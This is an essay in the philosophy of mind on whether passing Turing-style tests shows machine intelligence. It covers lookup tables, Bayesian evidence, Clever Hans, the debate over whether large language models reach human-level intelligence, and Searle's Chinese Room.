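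McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, questions the verdict that such a table lacks intelligence. He supposes that a computer model of Aunt Bertha could think, even if nobody knew whether it was conscious. Software that prepares programs to run often rewrites them to make them faster. For instance, where a program would go back and repeat an instruction three times, the software may write the instruction out three times. Since the conversation lasts only an hour, one could in principle keep rewriting the model until it became the table, a gigantic set of conditional instructions that specify what to type next given what the judge has typed so far. No step changes the model's behaviour, and McDermott sees no plausible point at which the model would lose its intelligence.

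Gradual arguments of this kind are unreliable because small changes can add up to a large one, as when a man goes bald one hair at a time. A more specific problem is that before the rewriting software can replace the model's reasoning with a finished reply, something has to work out what the model would say after exactly that conversation. McDermott calls the rewriting mindless, but working out the reply is the same work that the model did when it was running. If that work was thinking, the thinking happened while the table was being made, and the table stores the results.

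McDermott argues similarly about a table written by people. It would be cheating for an actor to secretly answer the judge's questions live, and still cheating if a crowd of actors recorded replies to every possible next remark just before the judge typed one. The actors could work two remarks ahead, then three, until they had recorded replies for every possible conversation, and McDermott finds no point at which the judge stops talking to them. It is hard to see why recorded output from a model should be any different. He has shown that the table could behave exactly like something that thinks, which Block accepted from the start.

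### How big the table would be

Suppose the two parties together type 3,000 characters in the hour, a slow rate of about ten words a minute. With 30 symbols to choose from, they could type 30<sup>3000</sup> different strings, or about 10<sup>4431</sup>, nearly all of them gibberish. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, as much as the answer to a yes-or-no question. Each further character therefore roughly doubles the number of plausible texts, instead of multiplying it by 30, which gives about 2<sup>3000</sup> plausible texts in total.

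| What the count includes | Calculation | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Every string of 3,000 characters | 30<sup>3000</sup> | 10<sup>4431</sup> |
| Plausible English of 3,000 characters | 2<sup>3000</sup> | 10<sup>903</sup> |
| Branches of a tree with one stored reply to each remark, if the interrogator types half the characters | 2<sup>1500</sup> | 10<sup>451</sup> |

The observable universe contains about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Even if each atom could store a whole conversation, the list of plausible English conversations would fill 10<sup>823</sup> such universes. The tree is far smaller but still too large to build. Both figures also underestimate the storage the machine would need, since an interrogator can type nonsense and the machine must have a reply ready.

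Other assumptions change the exponent but not the conclusion. Block allows a hundred sentences, each with 10<sup>15</sup> possibilities, which gives 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations. McDermott restricts the vocabulary and lets the judge type up to 500 characters at a time, but the tree still needs about 10<sup>367</sup> branches at a single point. Over roughly 50 exchanges, it grows to more than 10<sup>17,000</sup> points.

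One of McDermott's examples shows why the table grows so fast. A judge says that his name is Pradeep and that he will ask about it later. An ordinary program would save the name in memory and print it when he asked. The table has nowhere to save it, so it needs a separate, complete set of continuations for every possible name. It also has to store a delay with each reply, because Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702.

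Block thinks the size doesn't matter, because the definition he is attacking is a claim about the concept of intelligence, which a single logically possible counterexample can refute. Pruss (2024) also argues that one can know a priori that a machine could pass Turing's test. Block still suggests ways to make the machine more feasible. The programmers could use Basic English, which has only 850 words, or let Aunt Bertha get bored and ramble. They could also combine a smaller set of trees with tricks like Weizenbaum's. McDermott objects that nobody has found tricks that shrink the table enough while leaving it a mere table. Saving the judge's name in memory already makes it a different sort of program, and anyone who added many more such tricks would be doing ordinary research in artificial intelligence.

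### How a short conversation rules out memorisation

Daniel Dennett suggested to Block that the definition needed only one more clause. The clause would require the system to produce its sensible replies without an exponential explosion, in which the resources needed multiply with every step of the task. Block answered that this was a condition on internal processing, so anyone who adopted it had accepted psychologism. Shieber agrees that the clause concerns what happens inside the machine, but argues that conversation can show whether a machine satisfies it.

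His argument starts with sampling. Someone who throws darts at random at a board and finds that most of them land on red can infer that much of the board is red. In the same way, a judge can hold *k* conversations chosen at random from all those possible. Suppose that the machine could reply sensibly in no more than half of all possible conversations. The probability that it would nevertheless do so in at least three quarters of the sample is less than

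$$e^{-k/16}.$$

The chance is about 1 in 500 after 100 conversations and about 1 in 10<sup>27</sup> after 1,000. The judge never has strict proof, but can make the chance of error as small as they like by holding more conversations. The same reasoning covers a machine that types at random and happens to make sense.

The rest of the argument concerns storage. A machine that has memorised its replies to half of all possible conversations needs an enormous store, because the number of conversations doubles with each bit of length. A store of *B* bits can therefore cover conversations of only about

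$$n = \log_2 B$$

bits. Shieber calculates that the universe could hold at most about 10<sup>184</sup> bits, even with one bit in every volume of the smallest size that physics recognises. He rounds this up to 10<sup>200</sup>, for which *n* is about 665. At one bit per character, that is some 130 words, or less than a minute of talk. At the slow typing speed assumed above, it would take about 13 minutes, still well short of Block's hour. If the universe could hold 10<sup>1200</sup> bits, the limit would rise only to about 800 words.

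A store as large as the universe would be useless in a conversation, because signals from its far side would take billions of years to arrive. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, accounts for this delay and calculates a limit of about 27 seconds of speech. For a store with a radius of one mile and a trillion bits in each cubic centimetre, the limit is 5.6 seconds. He also answers Block's speculation that infinitely divisible matter might fit the tapes inside a head. According to work on quantum gravity, the surface area of a region limits how much information it can hold, however finely its matter divides.

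The calculation depends on the judge asking unpredictable questions. If people nearly always ask the same few hundred questions, a small table of stored answers will do very well. Shieber gives the example of a rigged demonstration, where the questioner keeps to subjects that the machine handles well. The transcript looks as impressive as one from a real test, but it is evidence of very little. Someone who reads only the transcript has to trust that nobody arranged the questions.

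### What the table refutes

Shieber accepts that the table is conceivable and that passing Turing's test therefore doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. He disagrees with Block about what a successful conversation is evidence of. Anyone who shares the intuition that the table doesn't think has to give up the constitutive claim, because the table has the right behaviour, and the capacity for it, without the intelligence. But this hardly weakens the evidential claim, because a sign can be reliable even if we can imagine it misleading us, and physics rules out a machine like the table.

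That is why Coelho Mollo can dismiss the table as a contrived case. He also doubts that intuitions about such an outlandish case deserve much weight. This is a convincing defence of a practical guide to real animals and machines, but it would not help Legg and Hutter. They offer a definition, which has to cover contrived cases too, so they can only reject the intuition.

The relay is a harder case for the evidential claim because it needs no impossible hardware. Shieber gives a six-line program that takes part in two Turing tests at once and passes each judge's remarks to the other. Both judges have a sensible conversation with a human being. The transcripts need not reveal what the program is doing, so a judge has to make sure that the machine cannot communicate with anyone outside. A judge who credits the program with the other judge's thinking can correct that mistake only by learning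 how the program gets its replies.

### Unintelligent processes that need no table

Shieber's limit applies to memorisation, but a machine that doesn't memorise may still not think. Block imagines a computer that stores the position and velocity of every particle in your body and works out what your fingers will type. It would solve the same equations over and over, so a longer conversation need not require an exponentially larger machine. Other machines might simulate your neurons or apply a complete theory of your psychology. Block says these machines are arguably not intelligent. To illustrate the one that applies a psychological theory, he pictures a tiny person inside a robot who reads only Chinese and has a manual that describes your mind. Someone asks the robot to name its favourite philosopher. The tiny person uses the manual to deduce which noise you would make and has the robot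 say "Heraclitus", without understanding the question or the answer.

These examples are much less persuasive than the table. A simulation of your neurons would have internal states that influenced one another in the same pattern as your neurons do, so it would be hard to argue that its processing isn't rich enough. In a footnote, Block objects that the causal relations among the robot's states don't mirror those among our mental states. But the Martians' processing also differed from ours, and he had called it chauvinism to hold that against them, so he would have to explain which differences matter. According to Shieber, Block said in 2002 that his claim about such simulations went too far.

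A more realistic worry is a compact program that relies on shallow methods, like Weizenbaum's but far better. It would fit easily within the physical limits. Shieber's test would show that it could converse on almost anything and had not memorised its replies, but concluding that it was thinking would take a further premise. Shieber states that premise without defending it, and says that some other argument against Turing's test might still succeed. Block doubts that all the unintelligent systems that could pass share any interesting kind of processing. If he is right, showing that a machine isn't a lookup table is not enough to rule out that it is unintelligent, and an investigator also needs to find out how it produces its replies.

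## The view that behaviour is strong evidence but can be overruled

A few minutes of sensible conversation would convince you that a new colleague can think. You would change your mind only if you discovered something odd, such as an earpiece through which someone else was dictating the answers. Philosophers disagree about whether the same conversation is equally strong evidence when the colleague is a machine.

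### The argument from how people judge one another

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, 2026), Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue from behaviour that the best large language models already have general intelligence comparable to a person's. They point out that we infer other people's intelligence from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads to check for understanding. No single test is conclusive, but evidence accumulates, and they think fairness requires the same method for artificial systems. Their conclusion goes further than saying that the models think, since a critic could grant that the models think about some subjects but deny that they do so as broadly as people.

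The reasoning is an inference to the best explanation, in which we accept a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. If a stranger mends your car, tells you what was wrong and answers your follow-up questions, her understanding of engines explains all of it. Luck might explain the repair, and a memorised speech might explain the talk, but neither explains both.

Chen and colleagues informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They do not require what no individual person achieves, such as never making mistakes or mastering every subject. They also do not require an intelligent system to work as a human brain does, set its own goals or learn quickly. Erika Johnson, in the University of California's account of the article, describes three levels of evidence. The Turing-test level requires basic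 literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level requires gold medals at olympiads, doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. In February 2026, Chen and colleagues judged that the leading models had reached the first two levels. They did not insist on the third because hardly any people reach it.

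These levels rank tasks by how hard people find them, but an inference to intelligence depends on how hard the tasks would be for something that does not think. A pocket calculator, for example, can easily multiply two eight-digit numbers in a second, which would put a person in the record books. Chen and colleagues themselves use the calculator as an example of something without general intelligence, because it can do nothing else. Their argument therefore has to rest mainly on breadth, and they need some reason to think that an unintelligent system could not do many different kinds of task.

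### What the Turing-test study measured

Part of the evidence for the lowest level comes from *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, a 2025 paper by the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen. In their experiment, each interrogator typed to a human and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the human. Someone guessing at random would mistake the machine for the human half the time. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that nearly 500 people took part, some students and the rest paid volunteers recruited online. The researchers tested two models that were then among the best, with and without instructions to play a particular human character. For comparison, they also tested the older GPT-4o and ELIZA, Weizenbaum's keyword program from the 1960s.

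| System | Instructions | How often interrogators chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | play a character | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | play a character | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | no character | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | no character | 36% |
| ELIZA | comparison system | 23% |
| GPT-4o | comparison system | 21% |

When GPT-4.5 played a character, interrogators picked it over the real human 73 per cent of the time. They picked LLaMa 56 per cent of the time, which was statistically indistinguishable from an even split. The researchers also ran a replication with 15-minute conversations.

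ELIZA's score shows that the interrogators were not simply guessing. But they still picked this 60-year-old keyword program over a living person 23 per cent of the time, so a single win in a five-minute chat is weak evidence. A high score over many chats is much stronger evidence. A system with a 23 per cent chance of winning each chat would have less than a one in ten million chance of winning at least half of 100, so luck with ELIZA's methods can't explain GPT-4.5's score.

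GPT-4o's score is a bigger problem for reading the table as a ranking of intelligence. GPT-4o can do many intellectual tasks that ELIZA cannot, yet it scored slightly lower. Bergen concluded that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness", and said that the successful models passed by making humanlike mistakes. Turing had anticipated this when he had his imaginary machine make an error in addition. The instructions also mattered a great deal. GPT-4.5 always had the capacity to pass, in Block's sense, but was not disposed to use it until someone described the character to play. Bergen suspects that the models can seem human without being able to work out what that requires. If so, whoever wrote the instructions deserves some of the credit, although human actors also take direction.

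### Fake fruit

The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied to Chen and colleagues in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. He first objected that a large enough lookup table would meet their definition without being intelligent. Like Block's version of the argument, this does not refute the claim that behaviour is strong evidence of intelligence.

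Maudlin agrees that we infer intelligence as the best explanation of behaviour, but his other objection is that this inference must use all the available information. With other people, we know far more than how they behave. We know that they are human, that they are using an ordinary human brain, and often that they aren't cheating with a phone. We don't know how the brain produces intelligent behaviour, but we have good reason to think that other people's brains do it in much the same way as our own.

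Maudlin compares this to buying fruit. You can normally tell at a glance in a grocery shop that an apple grew on a tree. If you learned that many people had spent a long time manufacturing things that look like fruit, a glance would no longer be enough, even though the apple looked the same. Engineers have likewise built language models to produce the kind of output that intelligent people produce. Maudlin denies that his caution is a prejudice in favour of living things on Earth. He would more readily accept behaviour as evidence in the case of a silicon-based alien, because it would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did rather than been built by engineers.

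This fills the gap in Turing's reply to Jefferson, who could have answered that he knew more about his students than about a machine. The comparison with fruit is imperfect, because whether something is fruit depends on where it came from, so even a perfect manufactured copy would be a fake. Intelligence does not obviously depend on origin in this way. But Maudlin needs origin only as evidence, which other evidence can outweigh. A shopper who suspects that an apple is fake can still cut it open or plant the seeds.

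Another commenter asked Maudlin whether a machine's results could ever be so good that he would count it as intelligent because of them alone. He said no, because of the lookup table. He added that language models prove that an unintelligent system can produce generally good output without being larger than the visible universe. They prove this only if they are unintelligent, which Chen and colleagues deny. The lookup table is clearly unintelligent, though Shieber showed that nobody could build it. Maudlin has replaced it with an example whose lack of intelligence is disputed.

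### The disagreement in numbers

Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, makes it easier to see where the two sides part. Let *I* be the hypothesis that a system is intelligent, and *B* the observation that it passes some test. In terms of odds, the rule is

$$\frac{P(I \mid B)}{P(\text{not } I \mid B)} = \frac{P(I)}{P(\text{not } I)} \times \frac{P(B \mid I)}{P(B \mid \text{not } I)}.$$

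After a system passes a test, the odds that it is intelligent equal the odds before the test multiplied by how many times more likely an intelligent system is to pass than an unintelligent one.

Suppose, for illustration, that intelligent systems pass a test 90 per cent of the time and unintelligent ones 1 per cent. A pass then multiplies the odds that a system is intelligent by 90. But suppose that training on a vast number of human answers lets an unintelligent system pass half the time. For a system with that training, a pass multiplies the odds by only 0.9 / 0.5, or 1.8.

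| Probability of intelligence before the test | After a pass, if it multiplies the odds by 90 | After a pass, if it multiplies the odds by 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48% | 1.8% |
| 10% | 91% | 17% |
| 50% | 99% | 64% |

Maudlin's background information affects the calculation in two ways. Knowing that someone is human raises the starting probability that they can think, perhaps to 99.9 per cent, so you will be nearly certain of it however little the test adds. Knowing that engineers trained a system on human answers lowers the multiplier. So reaching different verdicts on a person and a machine with identical transcripts need not be a double standard. An examiner who learns that a student saw the exam paper the night before makes the same adjustment.

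Chen and colleagues can reply that the argument depends on the figure of 50 per cent, which nobody has measured. To measure it, someone would have to train systems already known to be unintelligent on human writing and count how many passed. Language models are the obvious candidates, but classing them as unintelligent would assume the answer. If the true figure were 5 per cent, a pass would multiply the odds that a system is intelligent by 18, raising a starting probability of 10 per cent to 67 per cent.

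They can also point out that small multipliers compound, so ten independent tests that each multiply the odds of intelligence by 1.8 would together multiply them by about 357. But the tests are independent only if an unintelligent system that passes one is no more likely to pass the next. If the same training explains success in conversation, in a law exam and in an essay, an unintelligent system that passes one may well pass all three. Evidence therefore accumulates across tests that would catch different kinds of unthinking success, but a long list of similar successes may be little stronger evidence than one.

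### A horse that could not add

Psychologists who study animals have faced the same problem for more than a century. In Berlin in the early 1900s, the retired schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten exhibited a horse, Clever Hans, who answered questions by tapping a hoof. Hans appeared to add, tell the date and spell words in code. He could answer correctly for strangers when his owner was away, which made fraud seem unlikely, and in 1904 a commission under the psychologist Carl Stumpf found no trick.

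Stumpf's collaborator Oskar Pfungst then ran trials in which the questioner held up a card with a number on it for Hans to tap out. Hans was right 98 per cent of the time when the questioner had seen the number and 8 per cent when the questioner had not. Hans also did badly when blinkers kept him from seeing the questioner. Pfungst watched the questioners closely and found that they leaned forward very slightly after asking, to look at the hoof, and jerked their heads up a tiny amount when the taps reached the right number. Hans started tapping at the first movement and stopped at the second. By making the movements on purpose, Pfungst could get Hans to tap without asking him anything. He then took the horse's place in a laboratory, tapping while people concentrated on a number, and 23 out of 25 gave him the same signal without realising it.

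Hans was competent at something rather remarkable, but it wasn't arithmetic. When the questioner knew the answer, a horse that couldn't add would do about as well as one that could, so Hans's thousands of correct answers were almost no evidence that he could add. Pfungst established this without looking inside the horse, by testing how Hans behaved under conditions that separated the two explanations.

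Conwy Lloyd Morgan, a British psychologist, had proposed a rule for such cases in *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894). Morgan's Canon forbids explaining an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would explain it. His terrier Tony, for example, could open the garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched Tony put his head through the railings again and again, lift the latch by accident, and take about three weeks to go straight to the right spot. A visitor who saw only the final result might have thought that the dog understood latches. Like Maudlin, Morgan thought that the history of a performance could change what it showed. In a later edition he added that the canon doesn't exclude a higher faculty for which there is independent evidence.

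In Bayesian terms, following the canon means starting with low odds on the higher faculty. That is sensible when the simpler process is known to exist and could produce the behaviour, as Tony's trial and error could. It is less clearly sensible when an animal does many different things and a critic explains each by a separate simple process, because a long list of simple processes may be a more complicated hypothesis than one general ability.

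### The opposite mistake

The primatologist Frans de Waal coined the term "anthropodenial" for rejecting human-like explanations of animal behaviour regardless of the evidence. If two related species act alike in similar circumstances, he argued, the simplest assumption is that they do so for similar reasons. The simplest explanation can therefore be the human-like one. His argument depends on common descent, which makes it likely that the same mechanism produces a behaviour chimpanzees and people share. Language models resemble us because they learned from human writing. That makes similar output likely whether or not the mechanism is similar, so de Waal's argument does not apply to them as it stands.

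In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro (2026), a neurobiologist who studies insects, says scientists have made this mistake about much simpler animals too. He describes an experiment by Olli Loukola and colleagues in which bumblebees watched a demonstrator and learned to roll a ball to a target for sugar water. Later, on their own, the bees rolled the nearest ball, although the demonstrator had moved one further away. Bees copying blindly should have chosen the far one. This check resembles Pfungst's, but here the simpler explanation failed. The result shows that the bees were doing something more flexible than repeating what they saw, though not that they reason.

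Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus (2026) give a contrary example in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*. Pigeons can learn to tell photographs that include people from photographs that don't, even with pictures they have never seen, but the three say it does not follow that pigeons can reason flexibly about anything else. Their main complaint about Chen and colleagues is similarly that developers train models on tests or on material that closely resembles them, so high scores may be weak evidence of how a model copes with unfamiliar conditions.

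They also cite a study by Edoardo Loru and colleagues, in which language models and people judged how reliable various news sources were. According to Quattrociocchi and colleagues, the models often reached the same classifications as people but gave confident verdicts even when the evidence was clearly uncertain, whereas people held back. Gilestro sees the same study as a case of bias. He reports that the six models agreed with expert ratings 85 to 97 per cent of the time, while the non-expert human participants did no better than chance. Yet the study described the models' success as an illusion of knowledge and the people's failure as the use of different indicators. Overconfidence is a fault in any judge, but people are constantly overconfident and nobody concludes from this that they aren't thinking.

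### Denials that no evidence could change

Gilestro calls the general pattern the mimicry trap. Someone assumes that a certain kind of being cannot be intelligent, sees it do something that would normally count as intelligent, and calls it mere imitation to protect the assumption. His starkest example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston who wrote accomplished poetry. In 1772 eighteen prominent men examined her before they would attest that she had written it. Thomas Jefferson later wrote that religion had produced a Phillis Wheatley but "could not produce a poet". His verdict rested on what he believed about Africans, so nothing she wrote could have changed his mind. Gilestro stresses that he is comparing the form of the error and not the moral wrong.

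He proposes seven tests for recognising the trap. Failing any one of the first three is enough to diagnose it. The other four matter only when a critic relies on such objections wholesale, because a single one may be sound.

| Test | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Falsifiability | No result would ever count as showing intelligence |
| Invisible absence | The critic says that something unobservable is missing |
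| Ontological precedence | The verdict follows from what the system is, regardless of what it does |
| Consistency | Machines face a standard that people do not |
| Goal-posts | A benchmark loses its standing once a system meets it |
| Mechanism | The critic dismisses a performance because of the process behind it |
| Contamination | Training counts against a machine, but education doesn't count against a person |

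If systems with and without "real understanding" would behave identically and also look identical inside, then by Bayes' rule no observation can change the odds that a system has it. The sceptic will end the inquiry with the same opinion they started with. Gilestro therefore asks sceptics to commit, before the evidence arrives, to a test result that would satisfy them. Someone has to be able to run the test, and the same result has to count in favour of a person or an animal too.

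Maudlin does reasonably well by this standard. He says output alone would not convince him, though he would presumably count evidence that a machine produces its output in much the way we do. But he admits that we don't yet know how we produce our own, so nobody can make the comparison.

Vannacci (2026) makes a weaker argument in *AI and the human mind*, another reply in *Nature*. He argues that only the human mind is a black box. Engineers know that language models work by predicting tokens (words or pieces of words), and he thinks this explains their behaviour without intelligence. On this view, a machine could be shown to be intelligent only if its known mechanism couldn't fully explain its behaviour. But a computer's behaviour always follows from its mechanism, so no program could meet this condition. People would also fail it if neuroscientists fully explained how the brain works.

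"Token prediction" also explains less than Vannacci suggests. It describes what the training rewarded, but not how the trained system does it, and you could not work out from it which geometry problems a model would solve. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, argue that calling the models "just next-token predictors" needs more justification than it usually gets. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, likewise deny that a simple training objective shows that a model lacks cognition. Vannacci would have a much better case if he could describe a shortcut in detail, as Pfungst did when he identified which movement started the tapping and which one stopped it.

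The legal philosopher Brian Leiter raises a more specific doubt in *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion on his blog, Leiter Reports. He argues that judges sometimes decide cases for political or economic reasons that they leave out of their written opinions. Models learn from the written opinions, so they decide cases by the official rules, as law students do. Anyone can check this by comparing a model's decisions with those of real judges, but it is less clear that this difference concerns intelligence. As a commenter replied, it looks like ignorance, and a clever person who had read only the opinions would make the same mistake.

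Gilestro's tests can reject definitions too quickly. He criticises the philosopher Luciano Floridi for defining intelligence as the processing of meanings and then describing language models as systems that process only form, so that no performance could count in their favour. This complaint is fair if the description is meant as a discovery about the models. But no evidence can refute a definition, including Legg and Hutter's. Under Gilestro's own working definition, the capacity to achieve goals flexibly across many environments, good performance leads almost as directly to a favourable verdict. He grants that others may use a richer concept if they say what it adds and how to detect it.

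### Changing the test after a system has passed it

After Hans had answered correctly in front of a commission, Pfungst changed the criterion and required him to answer correctly for people who didn't know the answer themselves. This was legitimate because Pfungst suspected a particular way of succeeding without arithmetic, the new trials would expose it, and Hans would have passed them if he had been able to add. The same check would be reasonable for a child who did sums only while looking at the teacher's face.

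Dropping chess as a mark of thought after 1997 was also defensible, though Gilestro lists it among the shifted thresholds. Korf could describe exactly how Deep Blue chose its moves, and McDermott could point to how little else it could do. These were reasons to think that something with hardly any intelligence could win at chess, and they didn't assume that machines lack intelligence. Dropping a test only because a machine passed it would be circular.

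Block rejected Turing's test as proof of intelligence decades before any machine passed it, so he has not changed his view, and Gilestro acknowledges that many philosophers were in the same position. Someone who accepted the test until 2025 and now rejects it could cite GPT-4o's low score as a reason to think the test measures resemblance to people rather than intelligence. But that would also make failing the test weaker evidence that a machine lacks intelligence.

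A sceptic who predicted that unintelligent systems would pass a test 1 per cent of the time, and raised the figure to 50 per cent only after one passed, made a bad forecast and should be less confident of the next one, even if the revision was justified. A sceptic who said 50 per cent in advance has much less reason to lose confidence. If sceptics make the same kind of revision after a system succeeds at conversation, then at professional exams and then at olympiad problems, the claim that an unintelligent system could have done it becomes compatible with any result. Pfungst's explanation of Hans never had this problem, because it implied that the horse would fail when wearing blinkers.

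## The view that intelligence needs understanding or aims of its own

The most demanding critics of machine intelligence argue that a system could do everything an intelligent being does, however complex the process it uses, and still lack something essential. John Searle says it would lack understanding, Tim Crane says it would lack a point of view, and Emily Bender says it would lack a connection between its words and the things they refer to. Their arguments don't depend on finding a failure, as Pfungst's case against Clever Hans did.

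### The Chinese Room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, discussed a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. If you ask people whether he ate the hamburger, they say no, though the story doesn't mention it. Schank's program could answer such questions because it contained information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some AI researchers said that it literally understood the stories.

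Searle imagines doing the program's work by hand. He is locked in a room and knows no Chinese. People outside give him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. A third batch comes with more rules, which tell him what symbols to hand back. He recognises the symbols only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions, and they call what he hands back answers. They also give him English stories and questions about them, which he answers in the ordinary way. Eventually the rules are so good, and he follows them so well, that his Chinese answers are as good as a native speaker's. Someone who saw only the answers would think he understood both languages.

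A computer running the program has nothing that Searle lacks in the room, so he concludes that it doesn't understand Chinese either. SIUE's *Searle*, a university outline of his later work, gives the general argument in steps:

1. Computer programs are formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have contents, or semantics, which means that their thoughts are about things.
3. Syntax by itself neither amounts to semantics nor guarantees it.
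4. So a program neither amounts to a mind nor guarantees one.

Searle defends the third step by arguing that one can interpret the same symbols and rules in any number of ways. A set of marks and rules for changing them could represent a board game or a military campaign, and the rules do not determine which.

Searle's objection goes further than Block's psychologism because it applies to every program, not just a crude one like Block's lookup table. Searle argues that a person could follow any program's rules without understanding the symbols. In one variation of his Chinese room, the man turns valves in a system of water pipes, where each connection corresponds to a synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The system produces the right answers, but Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand them.

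### Whether the whole room understands

According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of the system that might understand Chinese, along with the rulebook, the stored symbols and the scratch paper. Searle answered that the man could memorise all of it, do the calculations in his head and work outdoors. He would then contain the entire system and still understand no Chinese. Searle concluded that the system couldn't understand any either, because it was just a part of him.

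That conclusion doesn't follow, because a part of someone can do something that the person does not do. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, mention in another context that a person's early visual system makes inferences about what is in front of the eyes, though nobody thinks that the person makes them. Searle considered whether a subsystem in the man might understand Chinese. He replied that the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. But this describes what the man knows as he follows the rules, and the two sides disagree about whether the running program knows anything more.

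Searle fairly replied that his critics' only reason for crediting the system with understanding was that it had the right inputs, outputs and program, when he had been asking whether those were enough. He added that the same reasoning would make his stomach a thinker, since digestion can be described as information processing. This second argument is less convincing, because anyone who interpreted the contents of a stomach as correct answers to new questions would have to work out the answers themselves, whereas the symbols coming out of the room already are the answers.

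The man's situation is also hard to imagine accurately. A language model with 100 billion parameters, the numbers that training sets, needs roughly 200 billion steps of arithmetic to produce one word or piece of a word. At one step a second, that would take the man more than 6,000 years. In a lifetime he could complete only a small fraction of the steps for one word, so it would not be surprising if he didn't know what the conversation was about.

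### What could show that a machine understands

Some of Searle's critics appealed to Turing's point about how we judge other people. Searle replied that he was asking what we attribute to others when we say they have minds, not how we know that they have them. He did accept behaviour as evidence. If a robot with a computer in its skull acted just like a person, he thought it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to assume it had a mind, until we found some reason not to, such as discovering that a formal program fully accounted for its behaviour. So Searle rejects the constitutive claim but accepts a qualified version of the evidential one.

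Searle thought that understanding depends on the brain's causal powers, which other materials might also have. He compared this to asking whether something with a different chemistry from chlorophyll could photosynthesise. But a chemist could test a new material by checking whether it used light to make sugar. Understanding, as Searle describes it, has no such product, because the room gives all the right answers without it. Searle knows from his own case that he understands English and not Chinese, but nobody can check a machine in that way. Until someone discovers which features of the brain produce understanding, his requirement will have trouble passing Gilestro's first test, which is to say what result would ever count in a machine's favour.

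"Understanding" also has a more ordinary meaning. A pupil who understands fractions can use them in unfamiliar problems, explain them and spot mistakes. This kind of understanding is clearly part of intelligence, and a teacher can test for it. Searle says the room lacks something further. That further thing makes no difference to any of these abilities, and it may be closer to a conscious grasp of meaning than to intelligence. Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, argues that human thinking and understanding mostly don't depend on consciousness. He points out that nobody objects to saying that a forklift lifts things, though once only people and animals did. The comparison works if understanding, like lifting, is only a matter of what a system does, but Searle denies that it is.

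### Competence without comprehension

Dennett credited Charles Darwin and Alan Turing with discovering the same thing, "competence without comprehension", in *A Perfect and Beautiful Machine*, a 2012 essay for *The Atlantic*. Darwin explained how natural selection could produce very subtle organisms without any understanding. Turing did something similar for arithmetic. Before his time, computers were people, who had to understand mathematics to do their jobs. In a passage that Durusau quotes on his blog, Dennett says Turing saw how to remove all the understanding from their tasks and leave only mechanical actions.

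Dennett thought that comprehension is an effect of many competences, and that we wrongly treat it as their source. He told Big Think that we send children to university to acquire comprehension because we think it produces competence, and that we look down on drill and practice. People often use his phrase "competence without comprehension" against machines, as though it described a kind of success that could never become understanding, which is nearly the opposite of his view.

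In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), Daniel Dennett argued that comprehension comes in degrees, and that creatures gain it gradually as each new competence adds some. Some creatures have only the behaviour they inherited. Others repeat whatever has brought rewards, and some can try out an action in their heads before risking it. People also deliberately use words and other tools for thinking.

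Dennett's view also suggests an answer to the Chinese Room. A Chinese speaker understands Chinese even though their brain consists largely of neurons, none of which understands it. Searle therefore has to accept that understanding can come from parts that have none, so he can't rule it out in the room just because the man, the rules and the paper each lack it. He and Dennett disagree about whether the right organisation is enough for understanding, or whether the parts also need particular physical properties.

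If comprehension comes in degrees, a system can have some of its component abilities and lack others. A student, for example, may apply a formula correctly but not notice when it no longer applies. In his gradual account, Dennett doesn't say how many of these abilities a system needs to count as comprehending, so two people could agree about everything a language model can do and still disagree about whether it comprehends. But a critic who accepts this account can at least name the ability they think is missing, so that others can test for it.

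### A point of view and aims of one's own

In *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, Arnold (2026) interviewed the philosopher Tim Crane, who holds that anything with a mind must have a point of view. Crane accepted Arnold's summary of his argument about language models. Hundreds of thousands of people may be questioning the same model at once, and its replies express all sorts of perspectives. If one person produced them all, we would suspect a breakdown. So the model has no single perspective on the world, and therefore no mind.

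This depends on whether the candidate for a mind is the trained model or a single conversation. Many conversations use the same model, but each has its own record of what has been said. Gottlieb and colleagues face the same choice between a model and its many instances. They call the issue very complicated and hope that their own argument does not depend on it. Crane's argument depends on it heavily, because the model as a whole could lack a point of view, as he claims, while a single conversation has one for as long as it lasts. An observer could at least check whether the replies in that conversation stay consistent, and whether the system notices when it contradicts itself. But if a point of view requires conscious experience, consistency is only weak evidence of one.

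Crane separates thinking from intelligence. He says that "intelligent" is a term of evaluation, like "moral" or "rational", and that someone who thinks unintelligently is still thinking. He denies that there is a scale of intelligence for the same reason. On his view, a thing needs a point of view to think at all. If intelligence just means having thought or reason, as it does for Block, then a thing would also need a point of view to be intelligent.

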